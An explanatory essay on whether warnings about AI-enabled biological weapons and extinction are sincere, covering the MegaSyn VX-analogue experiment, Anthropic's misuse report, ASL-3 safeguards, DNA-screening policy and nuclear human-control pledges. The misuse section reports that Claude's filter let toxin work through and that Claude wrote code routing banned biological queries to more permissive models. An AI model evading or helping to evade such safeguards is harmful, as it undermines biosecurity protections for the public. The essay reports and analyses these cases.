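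The suspicion is hardest to answer when outsiders can't check a claim. The National (2026) quoted someone on X who complained that Anthropic "says more stuff that cannot be verified" and that journalists repeat it. Heidy Khlaaf, who had called Anthropic's nuclear filter "security theater", made a more detailed complaint when the company withheld a model from public release because of its hacking ability. According to the AI Now Institute, she pointed out that Anthropic had published no comparison with existing security tools and no rate of false alarms. Withholding the model suited the company's "safety first" image and stopped independent experts from testing its claims. Another commentator, Ajder, thought the claims looked substantial.

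One reply to the suspicion that the warnings are marketing is that calling a product dangerous may impress some customers but also attracts lawyers and regulators. The suspicion also fits some warnings better than others. A customer might want a model that knows as much as a virologist, but not one that might disobey its owner.

Many people who give similar warnings have no AI to sell. Yudkowsky was writing about human extinction years before chatbots were on sale. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) cites an Institute for Security and Technology survey of over a hundred national security specialists, 70 per cent of whom thought that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. Such experts are not trying to sell Claude, though they may have other reasons to stress threats.

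### Rules that suit large companies

Safety rules can protect a large company from competition. If a hypothetical law required tests costing $10 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of its revenue on testing, while a start-up with $5 million in revenue would have to close. The large company could therefore gain from campaigning for the law, whether or not it was sincere about safety.

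Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), its report on suspicious uses of Claude, concludes that the only safe way to provide the most advanced biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users. Critics can cite this conclusion as a reason to question Anthropic's motives. A company with millions of customers can check who they are and record what they ask, but a developer who lets anyone download a model can't, so the proposal would rule out that developer's whole way of working.

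But a rule can favour large companies and still prevent harm. Drug trials cost far more than most small firms can pay, and they keep dangerous medicines off the market. Lawmakers can exempt small developers or pay for their tests. Asking what a particular rule would prevent is therefore more useful than asking who proposed it.

Some biologists doubt, for reasons unrelated to motives, how much restricting advanced AI models would reduce biological threats. Jason Kaelber studies how viruses jump between species and uses AI in bioengineering. In *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, Kaelber (2026) expects that slowing the most advanced models, or strengthening their safeguards, would do less against biological threats than against hacking. Chatbots are not the main tools for designing proteins and viruses, so a law written for chatbots could burden their makers without covering the more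 important design software.

### Attention to present harms

In January 2024 many newspapers reported that AI researchers saw a 5 per cent chance of human extinction. The figure came from an AI Impacts survey of 2,778 researchers, half of whom put the chance of extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, at 5 per cent or more. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he called vague ideas about such outcomes "a smokescreen" that hides "more urgent issues that are happening right now". Other critics of the preoccupation with extinction pointed to discrimination, privacy and workers' rights.

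The critics in this case pointed out that AI Impacts, which is not an AI company, had received money from supporters of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has come to see AI as a threat to humanity. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, had refused to take part because of the questions. Some asked people to assume that someone would eventually build a machine better than humans at every task, and he thought almost any answer to those could support an alarming conclusion.

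Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it is worth knowing whether most AI researchers take the danger seriously, and that different concerns "add together as an emphasis to be careful". In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about catastrophe did not consistently make people care less about present harms, which supports Grace as far as individual readers go. The experiments can't rule out that officials and research funders, who have limited time and money, neglect one problem for the other.

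The accusations also conflict. If companies warn of catastrophe because they want regulation, they are not doing it to keep regulators away. They might want rules about distant dangers instead of present ones, but a critic who believes this should be able to show that the companies resist rules about present dangers.

### What a motive can and can't show

Whether a warning is good evidence depends partly on how likely the speaker would have been to give it if there were no danger. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a reader puts the chance of a danger at 10 per cent, and that an impartial expert would warn of it 90 per cent of the time if it were real and 10 per cent of the time if it weren't. Hearing the warning should raise the reader's estimate to 50 per cent.

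A company that profits from warnings might give one nine times in ten if the danger were real and six times in ten if it weren't. A reader who initially put the chance of danger at 10 per cent should raise that estimate only to about 14 per cent after hearing the warning. If the company would give the warning whether or not the danger were real, the estimate should stay at 10 per cent.

The estimate doesn't fall below 10 per cent in any of these cases. Learning that a company gains from a warning removes the support its word had given, but it isn't evidence of safety. Readers who worry because of what beginners managed in a laboratory, or how models did on a virology exam, have no reason to worry less when they learn that Anthropic is about to sell shares.

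Sceptics can have motives too. A scientist who designs molecules by computer may fear that alarm about the method will lead to restrictions on it. That fear is a reason to check the scientist's argument, but it does not show that the argument is wrong.

### Forty thousand molecules in six hours

People can exaggerate a risk without having a motive to do so. One of the most repeated figures in the debate began as a careful demonstration by Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug-discovery company in North Carolina. The organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons had invited the company to speak about how its technology could be misused. Its chief executive, Sean Ekins, and a colleague, Fabio Urbina, had never considered the question before.

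Their software, MegaSyn, generates molecules and scores them, normally penalising predicted toxicity. For the conference, they made it reward predicted toxicity instead and steered it towards molecules resembling the nerve agent VX. In less than six hours it generated 40,000 molecules that met the team's threshold, Ekins recounts in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*. VX itself was among them, though nobody had entered its exact structure, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*.

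The software produced a list of molecules with predicted toxicity scores, and many of them, but not all, scored as more toxic than VX. The team didn't make or test any of the molecules, or look into whether chemists could make some of the new ones. *Why did we publish on Dual Use of AI?*, a post by the team, calls the work "incredibly preliminary". The team treated the reappearance of VX as sufficient proof and stopped there. Its reappearance is a fair argument that the software was not producing nonsense, but it doesn't show how many of the other molecules would really be poisonous.

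Even a very poisonous molecule may be useless as a weapon. Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, pointed out that an attacker would also need one that is practical to make and handle, which toxicity scores don't measure. No one needs a deadlier nerve agent than those that already exist. Von Csefalvay feared that alarming headlines would lead to rules that hampered honest chemists without stopping a determined government. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, also thought regulation was premature, because past weapons programmes had often failed at things that seemed possible in theory.

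In *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*, Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues (2022) called the result a wake-up call but added that known chemical weapons are easier to make than new ones. Cédric Invernizzi co-wrote both this paper and the original one, so at least one of the people who raised the alarm agreed on this point with those who wanted to calm it.

Coverage soon omitted these limits. Asimov Press' *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions* describes "doomsday headlines" in several publications and quotes a commentator who imagined an attack unlike any before. In August 2022, Patja, Sewell and colleagues (2022) introduced *Sean Ekins and Filippa Lentzos on a Teachable Moment for Dual-Use*, a podcast with two of the paper's authors. Their introduction described the molecules as thousands of new weapons "equally as toxic as, if not more toxic than" VX and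 left out the word "predicted".

The publicity did not harm the company. Ekins says it led to a White House briefing, a call from the FBI, and approaches from companies and agencies with business ideas. But the attention doesn't seem to have been planned. The journal's editors and reviewers had cut details from the paper, and the journal then accidentally published it before telling the authors. The company also refused to share the molecules with strangers who emailed to ask for them.

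MIT Technology Review was still using the figure in September 2026, in an article on biological weapons and AI. The headline of the Japanese edition, *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) ("The day AI produces biological weapons"), went on to call 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours a shock. Nerve agents are chemicals and can't infect anyone, so a list of them doesn't show whether AI could help start an epidemic.

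Some accounts still acknowledge the experiment's limits. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of cancer drug design from October 2026, presents the experiment as showing how easily someone can redirect such software, not how toxic the molecules were. That conclusion is less exciting, but it holds even if none of the molecules on the list would work. A number like 40,000 probably lasts because it fits into a headline, while the caveat that it came from a computer model nobody checked does not.

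### A resignation and an estimate

Jacob Coxon announced on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic. MIT Technology Review reports that he accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked before, of acting irresponsibly. He wrote on X that the people developing AI really believe it could kill everyone before the decade ends. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10 per cent. A few days later Amodei called for slower progress, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed.

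Coxon's case doesn't fit well with the idea that warnings are advertising, because he attacked his employer shortly before it planned to sell shares, and he gave up his job. This is good evidence that he was sincere, but sincere people can be mistaken. Coxon and Hubinger had also worked at the same company, so their agreement counts for less than if they had reached the same view separately.

Hubinger's estimate changed as it spread. In Portside, Jetelina described it as an over 10 per cent chance that humanity will be wiped out by 2030, apparently combining Hubinger's number with Coxon's deadline. If a 10 per cent risk were spread evenly over ten years, only about a third of it would fall before 2030.

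### Anthropic's five cases

Two days after Coxon's announcement, Anthropic published its report on misuse. Most of it covers hacking, propaganda, fraud and conventional weapons, but journalists concentrated on five cases of biological research. Bettelheim and Owens wrote that the week's warnings about the destruction of humanity were "refocusing attention" on dangerous experiments. The two subjects have little to do with each other. In all five cases people used Claude as a tool, and most or all of them were trained scientists, so the cases are not evidence that an AI would attack anyone by itself or that a chatbot can turn a beginner into a virologist.

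| Subject of the research | Help from Claude | What Anthropic's biological filter did |
|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya, a virus spread by mosquitoes | A grant application | Blocked the request |
| Bird flu | Planning, data analysis and editing | Confined the work to Claude's weakest models |
| The virus family that includes smallpox | A complete grant application | Let it through |
| Animal venoms | A catalogue and design system, meant for new medicines | Mostly let it through |
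| Toxins and a viral protein | Computer redesign and progress reports | Mostly let it through |

Anthropic banned accounts in these cases, but its filter stopped only the chikungunya request outright, and Claude later helped to edit documents from that same research. The filter let the work on venoms and toxins through because Anthropic had designed it to keep novices away from known weapons, not to evaluate experts' work on new compounds. Several headlines nevertheless said that Anthropic had "blocked" the misuse, and a subheading on Gounder's article said it had blocked "five concerning chats".

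Parts of the report would make poor advertising. After Anthropic banned the platform behind the chikungunya request, its operator returned within days. Claude then wrote much of the code that sent biological questions to other companies' more permissive models. Anthropic describes the help in the bird flu case as mainly clerical. A company has little reason to invent such admissions, so they deserve more trust than its general statements about danger. Other details might well impress readers, such as Claude Opus 5 drafting an entire grant application in about an hour.

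Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic withheld the scientists' names, institutions and countries because it doesn't accuse them of anything and identifying them could put them at risk. According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, one outsider, Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, reviewed the report before its release and called the findings "chilling". But a review of the report alone wouldn't verify the conversations behind it.

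### What experts and journalists made of them

Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that all the pathogens in the cases occur naturally somewhere and threaten public health, so studying them is not suspicious in itself. A military institute's involvement is not suspicious in itself either, since the American armed forces also study diseases that might infect their troops. Koblentz thought it was impossible to tell from the report whether any of the work belonged to a weapons programme. To judge that, he would want to know the researchers' publications, funding and affiliations, and what other evidence suggests that the country has such a programme.

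Anthropic treats the users' efforts to disguise their location as a warning sign. Koblentz agreed that secrecy can indicate a weapons programme, but said it could equally reflect scientists trying to get the best tools for their careers. The second explanation is at least as plausible, because Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in these countries and even an honest researcher there has to evade its controls. The request to keep descriptions of toxins vague in progress reports is harder to explain innocently, though scientists also hide unpublished work from rivals.

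Anthropic wrote of the scientists, "We do not assert that they intended harm", and said that the cases were not evidence of an imminent threat. It also searched thirty days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* kept this caution, describing research that "could potentially aid" weapons development, but the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* stated that researchers had used the models "to develop biological weapons".

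Specialists writing for the public could overstate the cases too. Jetelina presented them as proof that some people are already trying to use AI to do harm, which Anthropic had declined to say. Jetelina was more careful about how much Claude had helped, writing that it had sped up the users' access to knowledge but that somebody would still have to grow and handle the organisms in a laboratory. Engadget quoted Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, calling the situation "incredibly nuanced" in an article headlined *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*.

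Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited Anthropic with catching the attempts and publishing them. He was alarmed that Anthropic had done both voluntarily, and that no American policy required anyone to assess such models for serious biological risks. Gounder made the same point and listed details Anthropic had left out, such as which rival model received the chikungunya request and whether it answered.

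No independent body has a duty to correct Anthropic if it exaggerates, and even if it is telling the truth, a competitor that finds something worse is free to say nothing. People who distrust the company therefore have as much reason to be concerned as those who admire it.

Scientists remained divided in the weeks that followed. According to MIT Technology Review, many think existing precautions are enough. Kaelber observed in October that people had received the insiders' warnings as anything from "prescient humility" to "a hoax or marketing stunt", and criticised both those who expect a superhuman AI to invent a virus that ends civilisation and the biologists who dismiss the subject. Some of these biologists, including Claus Wilke and David Bellamy, know AI well and have experience designing viruses, so ignorance doesn't explain their doubts.

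Kaelber thinks AI can't yet invent a new virus from nothing, but already helps moderately skilled people change existing ones. Kaelber bases this on how often designs succeed in the laboratory. When scientists used computers to design proteins that attach to a chosen target, about one in a thousand worked in 2022 and about half in 2025. A small team can now do work it once couldn't. Other laboratories can check these success rates without having to trust an AI company.

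## What have companies and governments done in response?

So far, companies and governments have responded more to the warning that AI could help people make biological weapons than to any of the others. It reached the US Congress on 25 July 2023, when Dario Amodei testified to a Senate subcommittee.

### Amodei's testimony

Amodei told the senators that some steps in making a biological weapon need expert knowledge that people can't find on Google or in textbooks. Anthropic had spent six months studying the problem with biosecurity experts, Fox News reported, and had found that AI at the time could supply some of this knowledge, but only "incompletely and unreliably". But Amodei saw "a substantial risk" that within two to three years AI would "fill in all the missing pieces" and let many more people carry out large attacks, according to the Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25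 Senate Judiciary Hearing*.

The senators had to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic published only a general account of its study, and they seem to have done so readily. Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023) described concern in both parties. The Republican Josh Hawley also worried about the companies' power. IBJ's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* reported two objections from outside the hearing, neither of which dealt with the biology. Some researchers doubted how soon "supersmart" AI would arrive, and sceptics said that exaggerating what AI can do helps companies sell it.

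The two to three years in Amodei's forecast ended in July 2026. By then AI had beaten virologists on a written exam, but it had not helped more beginners finish Active Site's laboratory trial, though that trial used models from mid-2025. Amodei had described a risk, not a certainty. Still, nobody has shown that AI supplies all the missing pieces, and a senator could reasonably ask him about the forecast.

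He also wanted companies to put new models through "a rigorous battery of safety tests" before releasing them. Congress has not required this, and the companies set their own rules instead.

### When a company can't rule out the danger

Anthropic assigns its models an AI Safety Level (ASL), on a scale loosely based on the safety levels of biological laboratories. A model needs ASL-3 protection if it could significantly help someone with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic first applied this level in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4.

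Anthropic said it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 was that dangerous, though it had not concluded that it was. It had ruled this out for every earlier model. In one of its tests, people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63 per cent. The groups were small, and the test did not involve carrying out the plans.

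ASL-3 has two parts. Classifiers check people's questions and the model's answers for a narrow set of dangerous subjects, and more than a hundred security measures make the model's files harder to steal. The security measures matter because a thief with the files could run the model without the classifiers.

OpenAI followed in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks, as having "High" biological and chemical capability. OpenAI said it was acting as a precaution and had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a beginner cause severe biological harm. Its definition of "High" compares a person using the model with a person using the tools available in 2021. Fixing the date stops a company from arguing that its new model adds nothing because an equally capable one is already on sale.

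Both companies thus put the burden of proof on showing that a model is safe. That makes sense when releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would be much worse than adding safeguards to a harmless one. In an invented example, safeguards cost $100 million, and a dangerous model released without them would do $20 billion of harm on average. If the safeguards prevented all of that harm, they would be worth their cost even if the model was probably safe, as long as the chance that it was dangerous exceeded 0.5 per cent.

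The objection is that nobody can prove a negative, so every capable model will eventually fail to meet the standard. The tests make this worse because a model that does badly on a virology exam probably can't help an attacker much, but a high score doesn't show that a beginner could succeed with the model's help. Once models do well on all such exams, the results can't be used to clear any of them, and outsiders learn very little from the label "High" about how dangerous a particular model is.

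Given what the companies knew in 2025, I think the precaution was right, if the costs were anything like those in the example. A critic could argue that the laboratory trial, which tested models from the same months, has since made the two decisions look like false alarms, but the companies had to decide before its results came out in 2026.

The same reasoning supports expensive measures much less. If a measure cost $10 billion instead of $100 million, the chance of danger would have to exceed 50 per cent to justify it, and being unable to rule out the danger doesn't show that the chance is that high. The safeguards also have drawbacks that a company may not count, such as refusing to help a vaccine researcher whose questions resemble an attacker's. And companies apply the standard to themselves, so they can relax it when a competitor gets ahead.

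### Rules on synthetic DNA

Governments have concentrated on a different stage of an attack, the purchase of custom-made DNA. Scientists order it online, and someone who wanted to build a virus might try to do the same. Companies that screen their orders compare the requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and check that the customer is legitimate. Stewart notes in *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* that typical screening produces many false alarms, which people must review at some expense, and that AI design tools might disguise a dangerous sequence. In one recent test, however, developers updated the screening software to catch most sequences disguised with current tools.

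Nucleic acid screening is much older than chatbots. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to the chemical synthesis of poliovirus in 2002. In 2009 several manufacturers formed a consortium whose members screen voluntarily.

Concern about AI turned nucleic acid screening from a voluntary practice into a federal requirement. *White House publishes framework for Nucleic Acid Screening* explains that President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI called for a screening framework to reduce the risk that people would misuse advanced models. The order also required companies to report the training of very large AI models, with a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The order came three months after Amodei's testimony, but officials were already working on screening,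 so the testimony may have had little to do with it.

In April 2024, the White House released a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA and RNA. It made screening a condition of federal funding for life sciences research, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from the US health department's preparedness office. Scientists with this funding were to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that declared they followed the rules.

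President Trump repealed Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The framework survived, but on 5 May Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days. They missed the deadline by 15 months. During that time, suppliers and laboratories had no indication of what the new rules would be.

The replacement policy came on 5 November 2026 and is stricter than the original. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that also works on biological threats, explains in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test suppliers' screening instead of accepting their word. Benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA inside a laboratory, will also have to refuse any job that a verified screening system hasn't approved. The rules take full effect in October 2027.

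Only people who receive federal research money have to comply. In January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat who had attended Amodei's hearing, introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which would go further.

| | 2024 framework | November 2026 policy | Cotton–Klobuchar bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Federally funded researchers | Federally funded researchers | All suppliers selling to people in the US |
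| Who checks the screening | Suppliers vouch for themselves | NIST tests it | Auditors, with surprise tests |
| Main penalty | Loss of funding | Loss of funding, for up to five years | Damages of up to $750,000 |
| Status | Replaced | Taking effect in stages | In committee |

The bill would also set up a way for suppliers to notice when someone splits a dangerous order among several of them, without sharing their customers' secrets with each other. Universities with a good record could get faster reviews, and harmless products would be exempt from customer checks.

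The Senate bill has not advanced since January, when the Senate referred it to its Commerce Committee. A House bill on the same subject was introduced on 31 August and went to the Committee on Energy and Commerce, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Both were still pending on 12 November, when NTI urged their sponsors to merge them and pass the result early in the next Congress. Bills that haven't passed lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce theirs.

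Three biologists interviewed by *Science* welcomed the November policy but didn't think it was enough, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* ("The United States introduces new rules on synthetic DNA"; 王, 2026). Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but wasn't sure that NIST would get the money for it. Kevin Esvelt of MIT hoped that suppliers would now screen all their customers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the policy applies only in the US, doesn't force owners of existing benchtop machines to replace them, and doesn't cover other ways of altering a pathogen. She would put more money into vaccines and hospitals, which would also help in a natural epidemic.

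### Why people who disagree about AI agree on screening

On 3 June 2026 two American think tanks published an open letter asking Congress to make screening and record-keeping compulsory. The signers, listed in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), include Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Meta's leaders did not sign the Statement on AI Risk in 2023, but its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, signed this letter. So did Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist at Princeton University and co-author of *AI Snake Oil*, a book about exaggerated claims for AI.

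The signers call the evidence on AI and biological weapons "genuinely mixed", and rightly say that support for screening DNA orders "does not depend on any particular view of AI". A trained virologist could be dangerous without a chatbot, so even people who think chatbots are useless to terrorists may support screening. Those who fear beginners, design tools or an AI acting on its own will also want suppliers to check their orders, because many of these scenarios require somebody to obtain DNA. The specialists whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in 2025 saw some risk of a human-caused epidemic even without better AI, and screening reduces that risk too.

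Screening DNA orders is also little trouble for most people. A researcher ordering harmless DNA may hardly notice the check, whereas a rule that delayed new AI models would affect millions of users and some of the world's richest companies. AI companies have another reason to like screening, since other firms do the work.

Those firms mostly support it too. Twist Bioscience, Integrated DNA Technologies and Ginkgo Bioworks endorsed the bill, according to *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework* (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, 2026). Suppliers that already pay for screening compete with others that don't, and a law would make those rivals pay too. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (2026), Hopkins counts this support among the reasons for the policy's progress, but also warns of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes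 rules to suit itself. Hopkins thinks foreign suppliers may adopt American standards to keep selling to American customers, which would partly answer Gronvall's concern about the border.

People can support screening for many reasons, so their agreement is weak evidence about AI. Kapoor's signature doesn't mean he now expects chatbots to cause an epidemic. Neither the Cotton–Klobuchar bill nor its sponsors' announcement mentions AI. The sponsors write instead about cheaper DNA synthesis, the growing ability to design new sequences, and competition with foreign adversaries. Warnings about AI have probably made an old proposal seem more urgent, but it might have gained support without them.

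### The charge of fear-mongering

The Trump administration has criticised people who warn about AI while accepting some of what they say about biology. In October 2025 David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a rush of state laws that he said were harming start-ups. He was replying to an essay by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, which was about Clark's fear of increasingly capable AI systems, not about biological weapons.

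Three months earlier, Sacks and two other officials had signed the introduction to the administration's AI Action Plan. Its biosecurity section says that AI "could create new pathways for malicious actors to synthesize harmful pathogens". The plan recommends that federally funded institutions use only DNA suppliers that screen orders, that the government enforce this instead of relying on suppliers' promises, and that suppliers share information about suspicious customers. It also asks the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government office, to evaluate advanced models for such dangers.

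Sacks's two views are consistent, because the plan puts most of the new duties on DNA suppliers and their customers, while the laws he objected to put duties on AI developers. But his remark does not represent the administration's position on the biological claim, since the plan he signed treats that claim as serious enough to act on.

It is less clear whether the plan makes people safer. Stewart thinks the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has too few staff for the job. He also points out that the plan promotes automated laboratories and larger collections of biological data, which could make design tools more powerful and easier for beginners to use. They could also speed up the search for new medicines, so the government would have to decide who may use them.

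The administration has been at least as concerned about dangerous research by scientists as about AI. Its May 2025 order, which called for the new screening rules, dealt mainly with experiments that make pathogens more harmful. Cobb's *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026) reports that the White House followed it on 28 July 2026 with a policy restricting such experiments and some research abroad. The policy also calls for monitoring the dangers of AI, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). Officials who suspect that COVID-19 came from a laboratory have a reason to want these rules regardless of their views on AI.

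### Human control of nuclear weapons

Anthropic built its nuclear weapons classifier with a US government agency, but governments have mostly discussed whether humans or AI should decide to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France pledged in 2022 to keep humans in control of that decision. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a US State Department official, publicly invited China and Russia to make the same pledge.

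Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed the need to maintain "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also agreed that their countries should develop military AI prudently. China had never before joined the United States in such a statement. The US Congress wrote a similar principle into a defence law the following month.

The statement is one sentence in the two governments' accounts of a meeting. It isn't a treaty, and neither government explained how the other could verify its compliance. It was easy to make, since neither had said it wanted to hand the decision to a machine. No experiment or incident seems to have prompted it, and it came more than a year before Payne's war games. It rules out letting a machine decide, the danger people know from *The Terminator*, but it doesn't address a leader's misplaced trust in an AI system's advice.

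In December 2024 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on military AI that asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views. A year later it passed another on AI in nuclear command, control and communications. The second resolution is closer to what specialists fear because it covers the systems that inform a decision as well as the decision itself. More than a hundred states voted for it, but the United States and Russia, which own nearly nine-tenths of the world's nuclear warheads, voted against it.
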